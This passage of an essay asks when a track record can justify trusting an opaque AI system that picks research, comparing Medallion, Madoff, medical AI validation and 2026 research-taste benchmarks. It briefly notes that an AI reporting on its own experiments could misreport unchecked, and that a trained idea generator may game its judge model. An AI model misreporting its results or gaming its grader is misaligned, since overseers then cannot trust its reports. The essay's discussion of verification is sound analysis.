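Renaissance relied on statistical tests, careful estimates of trading costs and a very large number of small bets. Zuckerman writes that the firm combined all its signals in a single model, which let staff see immediately whether a new signal's likely gains exceeded its costs. Whyte (2020) reports in *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* that Medallion holds thousands of positions at a time, some for up to a week or two. Mercer reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades.

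If each trade gains or loses $1, a 50.75% hit rate earns an average of 1.5 cents per trade ($0.5075 − $0.4925 = $0.015), and a trading cost of 2 cents would turn that profit into a loss. With an edge this small, estimating costs correctly matters as much as finding the signal.

A small edge is easy to confirm if there are enough trades. Under the same 5% test as before, an observed hit rate of 50.75% stands out from chance after

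n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.0075)² ≈ 17,000 independent trades

The fund needs about 35,000 trades for an 80% chance of passing. If it completed 1,000 independent trades a day, it would reach 17,000 in 17 trading days.

But trades that finish on the same day are rarely independent. If their outcomes have a correlation of just 0.01, 1,000 trades a day provide only as much evidence as about 91 independent ones. Collecting the equivalent of 17,000 independent trades then takes about nine months, which is still fast enough to be useful. A single signal produces fewer trades than the whole fund, so it would take longer to confirm.

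The 50.75% figure is secondhand. A Wealth of Common Sense gives roughly 51%, and Econlib's *Wall Street Mysteries* gives between 50% and 51% after transaction costs. These accounts may all come from Zuckerman's reporting, in which case they don't confirm one another.

Medallion's returns offer a rough check. From its yearly results, *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) estimates a Sharpe ratio, the measure of return relative to risk, of about 2.7. If bets are independent, equal in size and successful 50.75% of the time, the yearly ratio is about 0.015 × √(bets per year), so a ratio of 2.7 requires roughly 33,000 bets a year, or 130 per trading day. That is plausible for a fund with thousands of short-lived positions. A million such bets a year would give a ratio of 15, so if Medallion traded that often, many of its trades must have won or lost together, or its edge must have varied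 from year to year.

The staff also had their own money at stake. Medallion stopped taking outside money in 1993, and Zuckerman puts the average employee's holdings in the firm's funds at nearly $50 million. This gave the people who ran the tests a strong reason to report the results honestly and to drop signals that stopped working. It doesn't prove that the signals were good, because people also lose their own money on bad ideas.

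CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2020) notes that even Simons briefly lost faith in the system when markets fell, and at least once overrode it by selling in a panic.

### A record that puzzled the experts

Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Whyte that he was "dumbfounded" when he first saw Medallion's returns. He tested whether exposure to known market risks could account for them and found no convincing explanation. By his calculation, $100 invested at the start of 1988 would have grown to almost $399 million by the end of 2018, compared with $1,910 in the US stock market. Even an investor who knew in advance which months to switch from stocks to safe government bills would have turned the same $100 into $331,288.

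The $399 million overstates what anyone could have earned. The fund appears to have paid out most of its profits to keep its size near $10 billion, so investors couldn't reinvest all their gains in it. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, also question measuring the fund's performance by compounded yearly returns.

A hedge fund consultant told Whyte that Medallion should be compared with high-speed trading companies, which need relatively little capital, rather than with ordinary investment funds. Zuckerman pointed to cheap borrowing, which Medallion could get because its results were so consistent. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, emphasized low trading costs, staff who stay and keep the methods secret, and the refusal to let the fund grow. These factors explain how a small edge could produce enormous returns, but they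 don't explain where the edge came from.

Luck does not plausibly explain Medallion's record. Its Sharpe ratio of 2.7 over 31 years gives a t-statistic of about 15, while the best of 1,000 unskilled funds would be expected to reach only about 3.3. But people study Medallion because it succeeded. Other quantitative funds tried to match it and failed, and some of them presumably also traded on patterns they couldn't explain. So Medallion is good evidence that trading on unexplained patterns can work, but not that it usually does.

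### The same firm's other funds

Renaissance also runs funds for outsiders, but their results have been very different from Medallion's. The largest, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), opened in 2005. In 2020, Medallion gained 76%. RIEF lost 19% that year, the Institutional Diversified Alpha fund (RIDA) lost 32%, and a third fund for outsiders lost 31%, according to investor letters cited by BNN Bloomberg.

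The main difference between Medallion and RIEF is how long they hold their positions. A Medallion investor told Institutional Investor that RIEF holds positions for six months to a year and that the two funds share only their software and senior managers. Medallion could adapt within weeks when the pandemic upset the markets. According to BNN Bloomberg (2020), Renaissance told clients that its funds for outside investors had too little protection against falling prices in March and too much in the rebound that began in April.

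The Medallion investor defended RIEF's models by saying "it's just the world is wrong". Anyone could offer this defense after any failure, and a client who has lost money but can't examine the models has no way to judge it.

Longer holding periods also make an edge harder to detect. A fund that holds each position for a week can replace it 52 times a year, while one that holds each for nine months can do so only 1.3 times. If both funds hold the same number of positions and have the same edge on each, the slower fund takes 39 years to complete as many trades as the faster one completes in a year. Its Sharpe ratio is about a sixth as high (√39 ≈ 6.2), so it will have losing years even if its signals are just as good.

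The comparison is a little unfair to RIEF, whose managers had the more modest goal of beating the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by 4 to 6 percentage points a year before fees. But the fund missed that goal too, returning about 8% a year from its launch to the end of 2020, compared with 9.6% for the index.

In October 2025 RIEF lost 14.39% and RIDA lost 15.6%, which Institutional Investor called their worst monthly losses in recent memory. InvestmentNews reports that most computer-driven funds finished the month flat, so a bad month for such funds doesn't fully explain the losses. RIEF gained 12.65% in November (Taub, 2025, *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*) but was still 3.6% below its September level.

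A year later the results had reversed. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* gives returns of 12.3% for RIEF and 22.4% for RIDA over the first ten months of 2026. An investor who judged the models by that month alone would have sold after October 2025 and bought after October 2026, though a single month is weak evidence either way.

Outsiders who bought RIEF because of Medallion's record were relying on evidence about a different product. The same managers built both funds and ran them on the same software, but Medallion's record didn't carry over to bets that took months to pay off.

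A more recent case is a fund at Bridgewater that makes its decisions mainly by machine learning. Bridgewater is the investment firm whose forecasting system roughly matched superforecasters. Kumar (2026), in *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025*, reports that the fund has raised more than $5 billion and gained 11% in 2025, when Bridgewater's flagship fund gained 34%. One year is too short to compare them, since the flagship had averaged less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024. The forecasting system's success doesn't show that the fund will do well either, because a fund makes money only where it is more accurate than the market price, and the system was less accurate than market prices on its harder test.

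### Madoff's invented record

An unexplained record may also be false. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, reported steady gains to his clients for many years, but he had invented them. His fund was exposed in December 2008 as a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones.

*Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009) examines 215 months of reported results from Fairfield Sentry, a fund that gave its clients' money to Madoff. The returns averaged 10.59% a year with a standard deviation of only 2.45%, for a Sharpe ratio of 2.47. According to Sherwood News, the fund reported gains in 198 months and a loss of 0.64% in its worst month.

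Medallion's estimated Sharpe ratio of 2.7 is barely higher than Madoff's, so a client who saw only the two ratios couldn't have told the real record from the invented one. Madoff's reported results over almost 18 years had a t-statistic of about 10. Tests that separate skill from luck couldn't expose the fraud because they use the reported results without checking that they are real.

Madoff refused to explain his method in detail, but he did outline it. He said he bought a basket of large US stocks along with put options, which pay out if the market falls below a set level. He said he paid for most of this protection by selling call options, which meant giving up any gains above a higher level. The strategy is real, and other investors knew roughly what it could earn.

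In a 2001 submission to the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2001), Harry Markopolos used this description to show that the returns were implausible. His own firm had sold a similar product. The strategy required options covering the full value of the stocks. Markopolos estimated that Madoff was investing $3 billion to $7 billion or more this way, but all the relevant call options on the Chicago exchange covered only about $8 billion. Even at $3 billion, Madoff would have held more than a third of those options, and other traders would have noticed.

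Madoff's reported results didn't fit the strategy either. Someone who holds stocks with this kind of protection should lose less than the market when it falls, but should still lose money. Madoff reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, though the market fell in 26 of them. In August 1998, the S&P 500 fell 14.58%, and he reported a gain of 0.30%.

Markopolos also described how Madoff kept outsiders from checking his trades. Madoff's own brokerage issued the trade tickets that clients treated as proof. One investor asked to send accountants from a major firm and was told that only Madoff's brother could audit the results, to preserve secrecy. The investor put in more than $200 million anyway because the steady returns were so attractive.

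Markopolos said he had no hard evidence of fraud and that Madoff might be extremely talented or might be earning real returns in some other way. An inspector could have settled the question by asking an outside bank or exchange to confirm the trades. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* reported while the fund was still running that traders and analysts also questioned the consistency of its returns. The scheme still lasted more than seven years after Markopolos's 2001 submission.

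Bernard and Boyle later showed how anyone with market data could have tested Madoff's claim, by simulating his stated strategy over the same 215 months. The simulated strategy returned 11.68% a year, slightly more than Madoff reported, but with a standard deviation of 10.72% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.657. More realistic option prices cut the return by about 5 percentage points a year. The firm Riskdata tried many versions of the strategy, but none reproduced Madoff's results, according to *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata*.

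The option count and the simulations depended on Madoff's description of his strategy. If he had said only that his computers found patterns nobody understood, Markopolos would have had no options to count, and Bernard and Boyle would have had nothing to simulate. A rough explanation can therefore help outsiders prove a track record false, even if it gives them no reason to believe the record.

Renaissance gives outsiders almost no such description of Medallion, so trust in its record has to rest on other evidence. A Ponzi scheme needs new investors, whereas Medallion has turned outside money away for decades while paying out its profits. Zuckerman told Institutional Investor that the SEC spent two years in Renaissance's offices after the Madoff scandal, and that he had never seen evidence of anything nefarious. These facts are good evidence that the profits are real, but they don't help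 predict how long the profits will last.

### Where research differs from trading

The laboratory's short experiments share some of the features that let Renaissance trade on signals it cannot explain. Each uses a small part of the budget, the staff can estimate its cost beforehand, and the test score is available soon afterwards. Mercer's reasoning also applies, because someone has probably already run any experiment that every researcher finds promising. A pick that the staff would have rejected is more likely to be new, but it needs more evidence.

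The laboratory can't collect that evidence the way Medallion did, because 17,000 picks would take more than 280 years at five a month. An AI system that chooses research therefore needs a much larger edge than a trading system for anyone to confirm it. Harvey thinks Medallion's bets are also probably similar in size, so their average settles faster than the average research payoff.

Trading results are also easier to score than research results. Investors want profit, and the market determines it whether or not anyone understands the trade. A higher test score only suggests that an experiment was worth running, and researchers may disagree about its importance for years. If the laboratory trusts its system on week-long experiments and then lets it choose year-long projects, it makes the same mistake as a client who bought RIEF because of Medallion's returns.

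Research has an advantage over trading because other people can repeat an experiment, whereas an investor who doubts a reported trade from 1998 has to find independent records from the time. But this protects a laboratory only if someone repeats the experiments. Otherwise, when an AI system chooses the experiments, runs them and reports the results, its reports are the only evidence that it succeeded, just as Madoff's brokerage issued the only proof that his trades had taken place. The laboratory's staff could rerun a random sample of the reported successes themselves, at a small fraction of the original cost.

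## Does medicine need to know why a tool works?

Doctors, like Medallion's traders, often rely on things they can't explain. But Renaissance keeps its tests secret, while doctors can usually read about the trials behind a drug. Outside researchers can also compare a diagnostic tool's predictions with hospital records. Medicine therefore offers much better evidence about when testing can replace an explanation.

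### London's case for testing

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should judge AI tools by their accuracy, even if nobody can follow how the tools reach their conclusions. His opponents wanted medical AI to justify its advice the way a human consultant would.

London thinks this standard suits structural engineering better than medicine. Engineers understand loads and materials well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, but doctors rarely know that much about the body. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but it was 1971 before the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for more than half a century, though it is still unclear why it works. They know from experience that a harmful dose is not much higher than an effective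 one, so they monitor patients' blood.

Explanations can also do harm if people trust them too much. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Trials then showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Other doctors gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a bone marrow transplant to repair the damage. They expected the higher dose to kill more of the cancer, but trials did not confirm this. In both cases, doctors adopted a harsh treatment because the theory behind it was plausible, before anyone had tested it properly.

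London adds that doctors' own judgment is often opaque. Patients may be older or sicker than the people in a trial, so doctors adjust the treatment based on experience. They often can't say exactly what led them to a decision, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. A hospital that rejects an AI tool for being opaque may therefore rely on a doctor whose judgment is also opaque and whose accuracy nobody has measured.

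He concludes that careful testing is a better basis for trust than explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete. Less accurate tools lead to more missed diagnoses and needless tests, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients in some other way.

This conclusion comes with the strict condition that hospitals use a tool only for the task on which it has been validated, just as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. London wants developers to test a tool on several sets of patients and find out where it becomes inaccurate. Trials should then compare it with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

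London's examples show that a convincing theory still needs to be tested. But because he chose theories that failed, his examples are not evidence that explanations are worthless. Insulin treatment, for example, came from the discovery that the pancreas makes something that people with diabetes lack.

### Simple rules against expert judgment

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of professionals with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as whether a prisoner would offend again after release. In all but one, the rule was about as accurate as the professionals or better.

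William Grove and colleagues examined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. More experienced clinicians did no better against the rules, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews.

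These results support London's view that expert judgment deserves no automatic preference. They don't show that opacity is harmless, because many of the rules were short formulas that anyone could read.

Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, the laboratory's staff have a good reason to reject the system's top pick if they know something missing from its data, such as a fault in the equipment the pick requires.

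### The asthma problem

In the 1990s, Rich Caruana and other researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each risk factor.

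A separate model made of readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they chose logistic regression instead.

Suppose 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they don't, compared with 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma. If asthmatics have routinely received intensive care, a model trained on past deaths will correctly give them a 5% risk. But if a hospital then treats them at home because their predicted risk is low, they lose intensive care and 20% of them die.

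An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this problem, because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care. The researchers found it by reading the rules. They could have corrected the figure for asthma, but they worried more about similar errors in the neural network that nobody had thought to look for. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues published a readable model of the same data. It showed the effect of each risk factor separately and was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried.

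London replies that the neural network was right about what it had learned to predict, the risk of death under existing care. A hospital could use it to find the kinds of patients who often die despite that care and might need more. It could not predict what would happen to any patient if treatment changed, because everyone in the data had received some kind of care. Correcting the figure for asthma would leave the same problem for other patients. London also warns that readable models can mislead people into treating an association as a cause.

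He is right that the error was in the planned use of the model, but hospitals still need a way to discover such errors. A trial in real use would probably have exposed this one too, but reading the rules was quicker and did not risk killing asthmatic patients.

The laboratory's past results could be misleading in a similar way. If managers always gave the riskiest projects to their best engineers, those projects may have succeeded unusually often, and a system trained on outcomes would learn to favor risky projects. Their success rate would fall once the system picked so many that other engineers had to run them. Running a trial to find this out is more acceptable in the laboratory than in a hospital, as long as a failed experiment wastes only time and money.

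### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a company whose software holds the medical records of about half of US patients, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model used a form of logistic regression, so it was opaque more because Epic owned it than because it was complex.

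Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an *external validation*, a test on people or places not used to build the tool. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

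The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in accuracy mainly to how Epic defined success. Epic identified sepsis from billing records, which are unreliable, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used a definition closer to the government's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

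A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients suggested that the model was partly copying doctors' suspicions. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors order when they already suspect sepsis.

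The Michigan result holds more broadly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies and reports an average AUC of 0.65, though results varied greatly between hospitals. One reason may be that sepsis is harder to recognize in very sick patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse results at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

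The laboratory could make the same mistake if it tested its system on proposals that already contained pilot results or a senior researcher's praise. The system might predict success very well by repeating what the staff already believed, so the staff should record the system's ranking before anyone adds such information.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and is harder to read than the first. Epic also addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and let hospitals adjust the model to their own patients. Three studies from 2026 tested it:

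- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared four US health systems, with 227,091 hospital visits in all.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions of sepsis to 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts.
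- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in two different ways.

| What varied | AUC of version 2 |
|---|---|
| Health system | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Definition of sepsis | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Scoring whole stays or individual predictions | 0.86 or 0.62 |

The second version was better than the first, which scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four health systems. Its scores fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The less readable version was more accurate, which supports London. However, the first version's inputs included antibiotic orders, so someone who read the list of inputs might have noticed the problem before any hospital used it.

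The new version still needed local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Dutta and colleagues also found that, under one definition of sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered a lactic acid test. Ordering that test is an early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

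The two Tufts figures differ because they use different predictions from each stay. The higher figure uses one score per stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. Out of 1,000 stays, about 33 involved sepsis, and the model flagged about 20 of those and 120 without sepsis, or six false alerts for each correct one. The lower figure uses predictions throughout the stay, as a clinician would see them, with about 24 false alerts for each correct one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, so that an early false alarm could silence a later correct one, the AUC fell to 0.53.

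None of the three studies measured whether the model saved lives, so even this widely tested tool has not met London's full condition. Testing helps only if hospitals act on the results, and in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version.

### Reliability without understanding

Some philosophers have tried to say exactly what could justify trust in an opaque program. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed *computational reliabilism* for computer simulations. They built on a theory by Goldman, who also wrote about how novices choose between experts. In that theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable:

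- Tests that the program does its calculations correctly and that its results match the world.
- Evidence that its results hold up when people change its assumptions or methods.
- A history of successes and failures with similar programs and methods.
- The judgment of experts in the field.

Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the idea to medicine in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They argue that reliability can justify believing a medical AI system's result without understanding how the system reached it. They add that a doctor needs more than a reliable result to decide what to do, because treatment depends on values as well as facts.

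A track record is one of the four kinds of evidence, but it is the laboratory's main one because its experts disagree with the system's most useful picks.

Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the *generality problem*. A process can be reliable in one group of cases and unreliable in another, and a single case belongs to many groups. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model's AUC for predictions over the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Doctors can at least look up the figure for the patient's ward. If the laboratory's system picks an unusual experiment on data cleaning, it isn't clear whether the relevant record is its success with data cleaning, with unusual ideas or with experiments in general.

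Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) give the main defense of readable models in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They accept that medicine relies on many unexplained treatments and that banning opaque AI would be a mistake. But they argue that an accurate diagnosis helps patients only if doctors respond to it well. People often reject an algorithm's advice when they find the algorithm opaque, are experts themselves, or have seen it make even a minor mistake.

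Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time by themselves. An opaque tool is right 90% of the time, but they follow it in only half of cases, so they end up right 82.5% of the time. A readable tool is right only 85% of the time, but they follow it in 90% of cases and end up right 84% of the time. The less accurate tool produces better decisions. (This assumes that which cases they follow has nothing to do with whether the tool is right.)

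Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, especially when the data are meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. Caruana's 2015 model is one example. Her argument is weaker for the laboratory, because research proposals are mostly text and can't easily be reduced to a few such measurements.

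The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. London wants trials that compare a tool with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients, and the results of such a trial would include any harm from doctors ignoring good advice. Hatherley and colleagues reject a blanket preference for accuracy, but they don't claim that readable models always do better. Experiments can test whether explanations improve people's decisions.

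Another objection concerns the patient's part in the decision. *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, by Bjerring and Busch, describes an opaque system that recommends a double mastectomy for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate but not why it recommends this over other treatments, so they can't properly weigh the options together. Holm (2023) discusses this example in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, accepting that validation may be enough for some medical decisions but arguing that shared decisions like this one require an explanation. The objection has little force when a laboratory picks a week-long experiment, although funders might reasonably ask for reasons before committing years of work to one direction.

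### What US regulators require

US law treats some medical software as a device, which means that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence of its safety and effectiveness before a company sells it. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria, which the agency explains in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
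2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion sets the rule for opaque tools. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. Developers can therefore meet much of this recommendation with evidence from tests, though the agency also finds it helpful to show how the software's logic applied to the patient.

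A tool that fails the criterion isn't banned, but it loses the exemption. The developer may then have to satisfy the FDA with evidence instead of relying on each clinician to review the tool's reasoning. This is close to London's position, because a tool that doctors can't check needs stronger proof from testing.

Software for urgent decisions can't qualify for the exemption even if it gives reasons, because a clinician wouldn't have time to review them. The FDA also worries about *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which increases under time pressure. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking and similar facts can be exempt from the device rules, but the same tool counts as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert meant to prompt treatment within hours would seem to count as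 a device too. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision becomes time-critical.

Evidence about one version of a tool may not apply to the next. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets developers of AI devices submit a plan for future changes along with the original product. The plan describes the changes, how the developer will build and test them, and what effects they may have. If the agency accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. Other changes can still require a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

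A laboratory that relies on a system's track record faces the same problem whenever the developer updates the system. The laboratory could decide in advance which updates are small enough for the old record to still apply, and what tests a larger update must pass.

### One treatment, many patients

A drug trial gives the same treatment to many similar patients and compares them with similar patients who didn't get it. If the trial assigns patients at random and the groups are large, a clear difference is good evidence that the drug works. Doctors can then prescribe it without knowing how it works, because the next patient will take the same drug for the same illness.

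Each research choice is different. Once the laboratory's top-ranked experiment succeeds, there is little reason to run it again except to check the result. Only the system stays the same from one choice to the next, so a comparable trial would have to test the system rather than its individual picks, for example by randomly assigning each available place each month to either the system or the staff to fill.

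Such a trial would be useful but slow. The four-hospital-system study included 7,401 cases of sepsis, while the laboratory would need almost five years to collect 290 picks from each side. The picks would also affect one another, because one experiment can make another unnecessary or worth running, whereas one patient's recovery doesn't change how well a drug works for the next. If the system used up the easy improvements first, the staff's later picks would look worse than they were.

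London's condition also raises the problem of how broadly to define the validated task. If the laboratory defines it narrowly, such as ranking week-long experiments on one kind of model, it can collect relevant evidence but can't use the system for unfamiliar work. If it defines the task as choosing research in general, the past picks may have little in common with the next one, especially for new kinds of research, where the system could be most valuable.

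However, the laboratory can accept weaker evidence than a doctor needs, because it is only choosing what to pursue. Drug companies make a similar choice when they select drugs for trials, often based on theories about a disease. London reports that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those in the final stage of trials fail. An opaque system could be wrong most of the time and still choose drugs for testing better than companies do using those theories.

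## How well do AI systems choose research so far?

The argument from past success first assumes that the system's earlier choices worked. Hospitals can check a sepsis model's predictions against patients' records, but people who test an AI system's research taste first have to decide what makes a research choice good. Some ask whether experts agree with the choice, others whether scientists later cite or pursue the idea, and others whether the experiment works. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and only some of the tests produce a track record.

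### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each one. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart with strong confidence, and a model is right if it picks the one that researcher preferred.

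Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of 19 models, with 60% correct on 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the same answers an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5's score is less than two standard deviations above guessing, and if 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would score nearly 60% on average. Fable 5 may still have a little skill, because its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. It also got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. On those 18, where both proposals answered the same prompt, models tended to favor the one that answered it more closely, although they were instructed not to.

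The experts behind the 77% figure agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgments, and the two-point rule raised it further. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, the researchers accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. The test also doesn't measure whether a proposal would work, so neither the 60% nor the 77% is a record of successful choices.

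Judges disagreed in the same way in a political science test. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models propose studies of American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a published paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question was more worth answering.

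Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost every model released since January 2026 to his. They still mostly preferred Snyder's questions to the models'. However, the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better, so a model could hardly have shown skill at choosing them. The result for designs is clearer, but it still rests on graders' opinions, and the models' studies existed only as proposals, while Snyder had carried his out.

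### Agreement with the research community

Citations, the references that later papers make to a paper, reflect the behavior of a whole field rather than the opinions of ten people. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train two models in three steps.

1. They took 2.1 million papers published through 2024 and made 720,341 pairs. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations.
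2. A model called Scientific Judge read the two titles and abstracts and reasoned about which paper had more citations. It answered each question several times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then made the answers that beat the group's average more likely.
3. A second model, Scientific Thinker, read a paper and wrote several ideas for follow-up work. Scientific Judge compared each idea with all the others, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. With eight ideas, one that beat five of the other seven would earn 5/7, or about 0.71.

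On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the accuracy of the best version of the Judge from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly higher than the 81.6% scored by GPT-5.4, OpenAI's much more general model. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

The more important test used 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period. The Judge scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training, so what it learned still applied at least into the following year. Tong and colleagues report that its judgment also carried over to fields left out of training and to other measures of a paper's reception.

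This is a record of predictions with known outcomes, although citations are an imperfect measure of scientific value. The predictions weren't research choices, because other people had already chosen and finished both papers. An abstract usually describes what the researchers found, which nobody knows when a laboratory ranks its proposals. The evidence for Scientific Thinker is weaker still, because its ideas beat those of untrained models only in comparisons of potential impact. Since it was trained to produce ideas that the Judge prefers, it may also have learned to produce ones that the Judge wrongly favors.

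Models do much worse when they have to come up with research directions themselves. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a library of papers published through the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of AI. They then compared the proposals with what human researchers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

One score measures whether the proposals cite the same earlier work as the human papers, and another measures whether they share the same ideas. To compute the idea score, a model breaks each idea into five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and checks which parts match. Rare matches count for more. Even researchers in the same field rarely pursue the same idea, so Zhong and colleagues also score the human papers against one another as a baseline. On average, the agents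 reached 26% of this baseline on citations and 18% on ideas.

The agents often found the problems people were working on, but rarely the concrete approaches. Making the group of agents up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap. Knowledge of 2026 didn't seem to help either, since models trained before that year matched more of the human ideas than later models that might have seen the papers.

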